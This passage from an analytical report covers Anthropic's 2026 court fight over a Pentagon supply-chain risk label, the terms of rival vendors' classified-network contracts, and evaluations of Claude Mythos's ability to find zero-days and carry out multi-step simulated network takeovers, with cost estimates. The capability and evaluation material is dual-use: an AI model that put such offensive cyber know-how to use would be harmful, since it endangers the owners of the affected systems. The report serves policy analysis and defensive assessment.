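The complaint about hostility is the weakest on security grounds. Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for public relations and of behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". A supplier that despises its customer may serve it badly, but Amodei's emails to Michael were respectful, and administration officials were also talking to the press. The harshest document is an internal message in which Amodei accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of "straight up lies". The government cited it in court, but a news site published it on March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the determination, and there is no sign that he had seen it before signing.

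As his last reason, Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the appeals court's opinion, adds that press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Maduro on January 3. Michael wrote that the query raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

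The court record does not establish whether the executive was worried about legality, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael himself wrote that the contract clearly permitted the use, and he identified no attempt to stop it. Amodei told the Pentagon before February 27 that Anthropic had no objection. A commander might still be uneasy to learn that a supplier was asking about a secret raid, and that would be a good reason to write rules about such queries into the contract. But the query is weak evidence that Anthropic would disable Claude, which it had no means of doing.

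The Pentagon had known about the two limits the whole time it was clearing Anthropic for secret work, and it had identified no supply-chain risk before March 2. The Pentagon's demands and the publicity had changed, but the limits had not.

### The California ruling

Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled against most of them on August 27. Her central finding was that Trump and Hegseth had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. To win on this point, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to show that it would have acted the same way without that motive.

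The government answered that it had excluded Anthropic because of the contract dispute. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and the government acted only after the company refused its terms. Its lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without commenting publicly.

This is a serious argument, because Amodei's statement of February 26 was both a refusal and a public criticism, so the timing cannot separate the two motives. Lin relied on other evidence. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "rhetoric" and "ideology", and in his memorandum, Michael cited the company's statements to the press as a reason the risk had risen. In one filing, the government argued that Anthropic might tamper with a model regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights, in which case accepting the contract would not have removed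 the risk.

The breadth of the orders is probably the best evidence of retaliation. A dispute over contract terms can explain why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why an arts agency should stop too, or why a defence contractor should have to give up its chatbot.

Courts usually give the government more freedom to restrict speech when it acts as an employer or customer. Lin held that this looser standard did not apply, because a customer does not order other companies to boycott a supplier. She added that Anthropic would have won even under that standard.

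She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, which generally requires notice and a chance to respond before it takes away a legal right. Anthropic lost its right to compete for federal work and suffered a public attack on its reputation at the same time. Lin thought talking to Anthropic first might have prevented the error, since the company could easily have explained that it had no access to deployed models.

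Lin found that Anthropic did not fit § 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk and that the designation was arbitrary. The Pentagon conceded that it had made procedural errors. The law required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measures were reasonably available, but the record does not describe which ones he had considered.

Anthropic did not win on every claim. Lin rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and ruled for several agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. She also stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose its AI supplier.

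### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On April 8 the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the § 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's litigation summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing the military's AI supply in wartime. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao, like Katsas a Trump appointee, called it "a fundamental black box".

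On September 25 the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, concluded that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. He relied mainly on three facts: Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users, and the query about the operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

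The statute covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Katsas held that this requires no bad motive. In the passages that Bot Mutiny quotes, he accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He answered the evidence about deployed models by saying that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber".

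This answer is stronger than anything in Michael's memorandum. Without updates, an army's model will soon be outdated, but each update brings in more of Anthropic's choices. The same reasoning applies equally to every frontier developer, however, since all train their models to refuse some requests. On this reading, the statute gives little guidance about whom to exclude, and the decision depends on whether the defence secretary trusts the company.

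The requirement to consider less intrusive measures could have limited that discretion. Katsas held that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and did not have to examine every possible use of Claude by every contractor. Such an examination would have been slow, but Hegseth had simpler options, such as barring Claude from weapons while keeping it for paperwork, or requiring Anthropic to disclose changes in each new version. Trump's June memorandum lets agencies rely on contracts to stop vendors from tampering with their systems, so the Pentagon should have to explain why a contract would not have been enough for Anthropic.

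Hegseth skipped the advance notice that § 4713 normally requires, saying the matter was urgent. Anthropic objected, but the court found any error harmless. The Pentagon had sent its supporting material on March 19, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused on June 3 to reconsider. The court also held that the need for speed justified hearing Anthropic's side afterwards. The claim of urgency is open to doubt, because the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude and Michael was still negotiating with Amodei on March 4. The Pentagon could hardly have removed a working system overnight during a war, though, and it may have wanted at least to stop new contractors from relying on Claude.

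The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" must mean something deliberately subversive and deceptive, because the words before it in the statute include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". On her reading, it could not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

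Henderson's reading fits the purpose of the law better. If "manipulate" covered every deliberate influence on how a product works, Congress would not have needed to list sabotage. Katsas can reply that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, after writing "an adversary" in 2010, and that courts should give the change some effect. But both readings can do that, because a saboteur need not be a foreign adversary. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words describe different threats.

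### How far the rulings conflict

The rulings conflict less than their results suggest.

| Issue | California court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | Trump's and Hegseth's orders, and the § 3252 designation | The § 4713 exclusion |
| Whether Anthropic fits the definition | No, under § 3252 | Yes, under § 4713 |
| Why the government acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
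| Notice after the fact | Not enough | Enough, given the urgency |
| Outcome | Mostly for Anthropic | For the Pentagon |

Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions on the narrower definition in § 3252. A judge could hold without contradiction that Anthropic is not an adversary but is a person who manipulates a product.

The findings on motive are much harder to reconcile. Hegseth signed the two designations at about the same time, and both rest largely on Michael's memorandum. He may have excluded Anthropic from Pentagon systems because of the contract, and he and Trump may have added the wider bans as punishment. That would explain why only the narrow measure survived, but not why Michael treated press coverage as part of the security risk.

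The government also gave the two courts arguments that are hard to reconcile. The majority in Washington accepted that the refusal of a contract term had caused the exclusion, but in California, government lawyers described a danger of tampering that would remain under any contract terms.

For now, the § 4713 exclusion keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon, while Lin's ruling lifts the bans that covered civilian agencies and contractors' other business. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

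### The petition for rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the panel's decision. The company's lawyers argued that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. They also argued that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and with Lin's decision, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required.

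Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defence secretary, supported the petition, along with other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The panel had already received 15 outside briefs for Anthropic and one for the Pentagon, though such briefs are a better measure of how widespread concern is than of how strong a legal argument is.

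By November 20, the full court had not announced whether it would take the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published that day, Morse (2026) predicted that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. If the court declines, Anthropic can still seek Supreme Court review.

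### Disagreement within the administration

Trump and Hegseth treated the break as permanent, but other officials kept working with Anthropic. Michael called the company an unacceptable threat on March 2, and Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." In April, senior White House officials discussed collaboration with Amodei, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Anthropic's new model, Mythos.

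Lin inferred that one group of officials was negotiating in private while Hegseth and Trump wanted to make a public example of the company. She thought the government would probably have made a quiet deal after the punishment. The designation may instead have been a bargaining tool, and Michael may have written the harshest memorandum he could while still hoping for a signed agreement. Either explanation weakens the claim that the Pentagon saw Anthropic as a likely saboteur, because a new contract clause would not make a saboteur safe to work with.

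Agencies can reasonably judge the same supplier differently, since a model that searches for software flaws under expert supervision carries less risk than one that helps choose targets. That difference is a reason to assess each use separately, but the D.C. Circuit majority held that Hegseth did not have to do so.

### Who should decide what a military model may do

The Pentagon's principle is a good one. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off funds for a war, but nobody elected Amodei. If every AI company attached its own rules of war, a headquarters that used five models would have to follow five sets of rules, all written by people who had not seen the intelligence. Joel Thayer, who filed the brief supporting the Pentagon, makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when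 a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

Thayer also accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, which is close to what Anthropic did. It stated its limits openly, left the Pentagon free to buy elsewhere and offered to help it switch. A truck manufacturer does not take command of the army by warning it not to drive through deep rivers, and Anthropic did not do so by stating its limits.

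The comparison works better for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails, so its warning about reliability deserves considerable weight. But Anthropic has no special authority on what surveillance a democracy should allow. If the law is out of date, Congress should change it. A private company may still refuse work it considers wrong, and its refusal does little harm to the state as long as other suppliers can do the work.

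"Any lawful use" also offers less protection than it seems to. No US statute bans autonomous weapons. The main restraint is a Pentagon directive on human judgement in the use of force, which the Pentagon can rewrite and which Trump ordered it to update in June. A vendor that agrees to any lawful use is therefore also agreeing to uses the Pentagon may later permit by changing its own rules.

The Pentagon was vulnerable to Anthropic's refusal mainly because it had put only one company's frontier model on its classified networks. It could have ended the agreement, brought in competitors and accepted some months of inconvenience, and Anthropic would have had little ground for complaint. The case for also labelling the company a security risk depends on a threat of interference, and the Pentagon never produced good evidence of that threat.

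The label may also make the armed forces less safe. Developers usually know the weaknesses of their models before anyone else. If a company can lose its government business for insisting that a model is unfit for a task, its competitors have a reason to say less about their own models' weaknesses, and soldiers may discover them in combat. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage such professional debate.

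## The vendors on the Pentagon's classified networks

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, 2026, the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had settled terms for classified work a few days earlier, and Google signed in April. On May 1 the Pentagon announced eight such agreements, all for "lawful operational use". OpenAI and Google both say they keep the two limits Anthropic refused to give up, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Their contracts give them much less power to enforce those limits than their public statements suggest, although OpenAI has more than Google.

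### The agreements of May 1, 2026

The Pentagon listed the eight companies in a press release, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, without explaining what each would supply. Emil Michael gave some indication on television, in remarks that appear in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified* (2026). He distinguished between companies with proprietary models, "open source" suppliers, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Together with what the companies are known to sell, this suggests the following roles:

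| Company | Probable contribution |
|---|---|
| SpaceX | Grok, the model family of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX |
| OpenAI | The GPT models behind ChatGPT |
| Google | Gemini models and cloud services |
| Nvidia | Open-weight models and software for running AI on its chips |
| Reflection | Open-weight models |
| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | Cloud computing for running models |

Reflection, an Nvidia-backed start-up, is the oddest choice because it had not publicly released any model when Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth in July why he had picked it. An American open-weight model would still be useful to the Pentagon because no vendor could withdraw it, which is also why DeepSeek is useful to the PLA.

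The Pentagon uses Impact Levels to rate how sensitive the data on a cloud service may be. Level 5 is the highest for unclassified data, and Level 6 covers secret data. Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. A model cleared only for Level 5 can help write a supply manual but cannot process a secret target list. The May agreements cover Levels 6 and 7, but some companies were still finalising their contracts at the time, and the Pentagon gave no prices or starting dates.

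"Lawful operational use" appears to be another form of the "any lawful use" clause. In her letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026) objected that the wording could permit both uses Anthropic had ruled out, and she asked for the full text of all eight contracts. One company did tell reporters that its agreement requires human oversight in certain situations (Altoona Mirror, 2026).

Most of the contract text remains secret. The Pentagon made its earlier deals with frontier developers as "other transaction agreements", which, Poulson explains, do not have to appear on the government's public spending website. The news site The Intercept had to sue to get more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted.

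### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI published parts of its Pentagon contract on February 28 and an amendment on March 2, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", but OpenAI sets three red lines. The models may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI relies on several safeguards to enforce these limits.

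OpenAI runs the models only in the cloud. It does not install them on "edge devices" such as drones, which it argues a fully autonomous weapon would require. This restriction keeps the models from guiding a drone that must finish its attack after jamming has cut the radio link, but a model in a data centre could still choose a target and send the coordinates to a missile that needs no further contact with it.

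OpenAI also runs its own safety systems and keeps "full discretion" over them. These include classifiers, which screen requests and answers and which OpenAI can update during the contract. On paper, this gives OpenAI more control over a working military system than Anthropic ever had, because Anthropic could not see how soldiers used Claude or alter it after delivery. Michael's fear that a vendor might interfere with a model during an operation therefore applies more strongly to OpenAI. Full discretion is also hard to reconcile with Trump's June memorandum, which tells agencies to make sure no company can degrade a system without the government's approval.

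The Pentagon seems to have wanted less filtering. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that this was a Pentagon draft and that it had rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then retracted the confirmation. OpenAI's denial is specific and the Pentagon now supports it, but the matching passage in the February 27 contract is blacked out. The request itself is not sinister, because a bomb disposal team, for example, needs a model that will discuss explosives.

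OpenAI's security-cleared engineers and safety researchers are supposed to provide a further check. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) found that the engineers can work at combatant commands and other places that support combat. They are there to help staff use the system, so they see some uses closely but don't see most others. The government redacted the contract's entire "System Oversight" section.

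The remaining safeguards depend on their exact wording. OpenAI's models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The original surveillance clause banned only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for monitoring with some constraints. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, quoted by TechRadar, said this text "left legitimate questions unanswered" about new and legal kinds of surveillance. The March amendment states that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. It adds that the Pentagon understands this to rule out deliberate tracking with commercially purchased personal data, the practice that had worried Amodei.

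### Whether "all lawful purposes" and the red lines can both hold

A contract that allows every lawful use can't also forbid certain uses without contradicting itself, unless those uses are already illegal.

OpenAI's main response to concerns about surveillance is that the Pentagon already considers mass domestic surveillance illegal. But the Pentagon considers some practices legal that an ordinary person would call mass surveillance. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) notes that the Defense Intelligence Agency bought Americans' location data without a warrant, with the approval of Pentagon lawyers.

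The March amendment therefore seems to forbid something the Pentagon thinks it may lawfully do. Courts usually let a specific limit override a general permission, so OpenAI may have won a real restriction. That would be awkward for the Pentagon, which made the concession the same week it formally designated Anthropic a security risk. Warren asked Hegseth whether he had offered any of the eight companies terms he had not offered Anthropic.

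Critics doubt that the restriction is real. They point to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", because intelligence agencies that collect foreigners' messages in bulk also sweep up Americans' messages and call this "incidental". The clause also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which the Pentagon could read as forbidding only what the law forbids. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would even count compiling files on citizens from existing databases as "surveillance". (Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but the public wording does leave the term undefined.)

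OpenAI also reported that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. The clauses OpenAI quoted do not include that promise. Carson did not believe it was in the contract, because such a promise would keep OpenAI's models out of much intelligence work during the war with Iran. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept that only publishing the contract could settle such questions.

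The limit on autonomous weapons is weaker. It applies only where law or policy requires human control, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the Pentagon interprets for itself. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes cannot loosen it. The published text only partly supports this. The sentence requiring testing of autonomous systems cites the directive dated January 25, 2023, but the sentence about human control gives no date, so the Pentagon could argue that it means whatever policy is in force at the time. That policy may change, because Trump ordered an update of the directive in June. For now, the limit on weapons depends more on keeping the models in the cloud than on the contract's wording.

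OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. To do that, OpenAI would first have to learn of the breach on a classified network, and then stop supplying the military despite having seen what Hegseth did to Anthropic.

### Google's and xAI's terms

Google's contract contains softer language than OpenAI's. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes parts of the contract that the news site The Information obtained, in which the two sides agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" is advisory, while OpenAI's amendment uses "shall not". Google also gave up any right to veto lawful government decisions and agreed to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Axios' *Congress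 stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's control over its own safety systems.

xAI has published no comparable terms. Fortune (2026) reported that it accepted use for "any lawful purpose", as OpenAI and Google did.

| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful purposes | Any lawful purpose | Any lawful purpose |
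| Autonomous weapons | Banned where law or policy requires human control | "Should not" be used without appropriate oversight | Not public |
| Domestic surveillance | No "intentional" use | "Should not" be used without appropriate oversight | Not public |
| Control of safety filters | OpenAI | Google adjusts them at the government's request | Not public |
| Basis of public knowledge | Extracts from the company | Leaked extracts | Press reports |

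None of the Google or xAI documents released to The Intercept has an oversight section like OpenAI's. This is weak evidence that the companies' terms differ, because the government had not yet released Google's and xAI's contracts for classified networks.

OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the terms OpenAI received. Either the Pentagon did not offer them to Google, or Google accepted weaker ones. But Google kept the freedom to turn down particular projects. After an internal ethics review in February, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware. Refusing to build a system is a firmer limit than building it and asking the customer to be careful, though a rival may build it instead.

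### Objections from employees

Google's contract caused the most visible protest. Close to 600 employees signed an open letter against it. Google had let its Project Maven contract lapse after about 4,000 employees signed a 2018 letter against that project, but this time it went ahead. In a response published by 9to5Google, the company said it was proud to support national security and remained committed to human oversight.

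In May, employees at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, asked it to recognise two unions for about 1,000 staff in London. Fortune (2026) reported that they want Google to restore its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Google had removed the pledge from its website in February 2025.

Others resigned, including a Google director who left in June over the Pentagon contracts, according to Collins in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (2026). The DeepMind researcher Alex Turner also left, and wrote in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that Google's restrictions were "even weaker than OpenAI's". In October, Biddle interviewed Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had joined to work on electricity grids, for *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026). She objected to any military work for the United States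 and Israel, so a better surveillance clause would not have kept her. The BBC found several more people who had left or were leaving, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

OpenAI had spent months considering whether its staff would accept "all lawful uses" even for unclassified work, according to *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026).

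Protest probably has less force than it did in 2018, partly because the Pentagon has alternatives. Google's managers know that OpenAI and xAI could take much of the work if Google withdrew now.

### What the GenAI.mil figures measure

GenAI.mil, which handles only unclassified work, opened with Gemini in December 2025. The Pentagon reported in May that 1.3 million people had used it in five months. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reports almost 1.7 million users by early July. ChatGPT and Grok joined on August 31. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that three million people have access.

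These numbers are large for a new government system, but "have used" includes anyone who logged in once. The Pentagon also counted "tens of millions" of prompts by May. If that means 20 to 100 million, the average user wrote 15 to 77 prompts in five months, or about three to 15 a month, which many chatbot users write in a day.

The Pentagon added that staff were cutting many tasks "from months to days", but it named no tasks and gave no measurements. Warren complained that the Pentagon's only evidence of success was the amount of use. The figures also don't cover classified networks, where a wrong answer could do far more damage than one on a travel form.

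*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official who said they could do in 20 minutes at home, with a private Claude subscription, what took four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil could not read the official's email, connect to other software or, for this user, build agents. The Pentagon counts "hundreds of thousands" of agents on the platform, so access to that feature may vary, or the official may have meant more capable agents. This is one person's anecdote, but it suggests that the Pentagon could gain more by connecting the models to everyday work than by adding another model.

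### The cost of changing vendors

Michael has called the Pentagon's earlier reliance on a single model a mistake regardless of the quarrel with Anthropic. He asked what would have happened if that model had fallen behind the frontier. Having several vendors protects the armed forces against a supplier that lags or refuses, but only if the forces can switch quickly.

Accreditation, the official approval to run on a given network, takes the longest to arrange. OpenAI announced on February 9 that ChatGPT would come to GenAI.mil. *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported the planned date, but ChatGPT arrived almost two months late, 203 days after the announcement. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes months of security testing before the launch. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release.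 A vendor new to a network can hardly meet that target, though updates to an approved product should go faster.

Integration means connecting a model to databases and to the software that people already use. Claude was embedded in tools from Palantir and other contractors, so the Pentagon could not replace it just by giving people a login to another model. Trump's six months ran out on August 27. On September 10, Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other vendors and the rest would follow by the end of the month. The work that ran through Palantir, including Maven, had moved "months ago", which is quick for the Pentagon. Palantir may have made this easier, because its platform can connect to models from different companies. But that makes the Pentagon more dependent on Palantir, which did not need to sign any of the May agreements to keep its position.

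The new model then needs evaluation, because it will make different mistakes from the old one. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Those reports are useful for judging convenience, but they do not show which model is more accurate. The Brennan Center questions whether the Pentagon has enough data about proprietary systems to check their performance. In the 2025 contracts, the Pentagon asked developers to forecast the risks of their coming models. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called this a conflict of interest. Developers know their models best, so their forecasts are useful, but the Pentagon also needs testers who do not work for the seller.

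When users switch models, they have to relearn which tasks the model does well and how it tends to go wrong. One official quoted by Vincent refuses to look at staff work that has not been through AI at least once, to force people to learn. Much of what they learn is specific to one model. An analyst who knows that Claude tends to miss one kind of error still has to find out what ChatGPT misses.

If a vendor owns the adjustments it made for the military, the Pentagon may have to pay a competitor to make them again, on top of these other costs. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* discusses Pentagon guidance from August 2025 on securing the rights to maintain and upgrade AI systems. Officials can bargain for these rights most easily before they depend on the vendor.

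### Many vendors and one clause

Having eight vendors gives the Pentagon less choice of AI models than one might expect, because three of them mainly supply computing and Reflection had no public model in July. Of the three American companies at the frontier, the Pentagon can buy only from OpenAI and Google, and signing more cloud companies would not change that.

The "any lawful use" clause contributes to this because it excludes any developer that insists on its own limits. It can also make the remaining vendors more likely to withdraw together. Suppose OpenAI, Google and xAI each had a one-in-ten chance of withdrawing in a given year. If their reasons were unrelated, all three would withdraw in the same year only once in 1,000 years on average. If the same event would drive out all three, such as a new directive on autonomous weapons that their engineers refused to work under, they could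 all withdraw as often as once in ten years. The true risk is probably in between, since Google's staff have protested far more than xAI's.

A common clause makes switching easier because an officer can move a task from Gemini to ChatGPT without asking whether the new vendor permits it. But the Pentagon most needed assurance that its uses were permitted when it had only one vendor, whose refusal could leave a task undone. With three vendors, it could let a company exclude a few uses in advance and send those tasks to another model.

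## Claude Mythos and the strategic weight of cyber capability

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, less than six weeks after Trump ordered federal agencies to drop the company's products. Anthropic decided not to put the model on general sale because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Parts of the government that had just broken with Anthropic soon wanted the model.

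### Why cyber comes first

Every large program contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider crash the program, read its data or take it over. Someone who finds such a flaw can report it to the developers, who write a patch. The same person could instead write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw.

Frontier models matter in cyber operations earlier than in other military fields because the work happens entirely on computers. A model can test an exploit on a copy of a program and get a result almost immediately, without physical trials or a factory. This quick feedback also makes cyber skills easy to train and measure. Models also ease the shortage of experts, so a state can attempt more, including threatening to sabotage a rival's data centres.

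A model does not need special training to develop cyber capabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes Mythos Preview's cyber abilities to its general skill at programming and reasoning. Every frontier developer wants to sell models that are better at programming, and those models will probably also be better at hacking.

### What the tests showed

Anthropic reported that in a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day flaws, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model needed no human steering to find nearly all of the flaws Anthropic described. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers,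 the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

Developers have patched all of these. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that will let it prove later what it knew in April. Outsiders therefore had to take the "thousands" largely on trust at first. DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* reports that the model scored 83.1 percent on CyberGym, a public benchmark, compared with 66.6 percent for Opus 4.6.

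*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is the best early independent check. Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could solve exercises at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack that would take a person about 20 hours, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts. Kimi K3 was later tested on the same attack.

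Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. At the prices Anthropic set for participants, the full budget would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on how many tokens are read and how many written. With three successes in ten attempts, a complete takeover would cost roughly $8,000 to $42,000 on average, which a criminal gang could afford. The model was still improving when it reached the limit, so a state could get better results by spending more.

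But the model faced no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in. In April, the model also failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the exercise didn't really test its skill on industrial equipment.

Another American model caught up within weeks. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), AISI reported on April 30 that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. (The difference between two and three successes in ten is well within chance.) Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it six times in May and also solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.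 The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 supplies the July figures in this table:

| Model | Results published (2026) | Complete attacks on The Last Ones | Average steps completed, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 2 of 10 | – |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | – |
| Best American models | July | – | 28.5 |
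| Kimi K3 | July | – | 17 |

AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete by themselves, measured by how long a person would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026, equivalent to almost a sixfold increase in task length per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, brought only a modest further gain on cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

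Sceptics cited by Epoch AI accused Anthropic of exaggerating, since OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5, which performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI's results show that Mythos Preview's cyber ability was real, but the model was less exceptional than its announcement suggested. Better defences are therefore more urgent, and one company's restraint could not contain the danger for long.

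### Who received Mythos

Anthropic limited the release to give defenders a head start. It expected such abilities to spread soon to people with no commitment to using them safely, and it did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive use, had 11 launch partners besides Anthropic:

- **Technology companies:** Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia
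- **Security companies:** CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks
- **Others:** the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation

More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. This imbalance is unfortunate because the volunteers who maintain much open-source software need paid time to write patches at least as much as they need help finding flaws.

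OECD's AI incident database entry, *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), records that unauthorised users reached Mythos through a contractor within two weeks of the announcement. In October, Anthropic replaced the original restricted-access arrangement with three tiers of access that security teams can apply for. These teams get the company's most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer automatic blocks on cyber work.

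### The NSA and the case for excluding Anthropic

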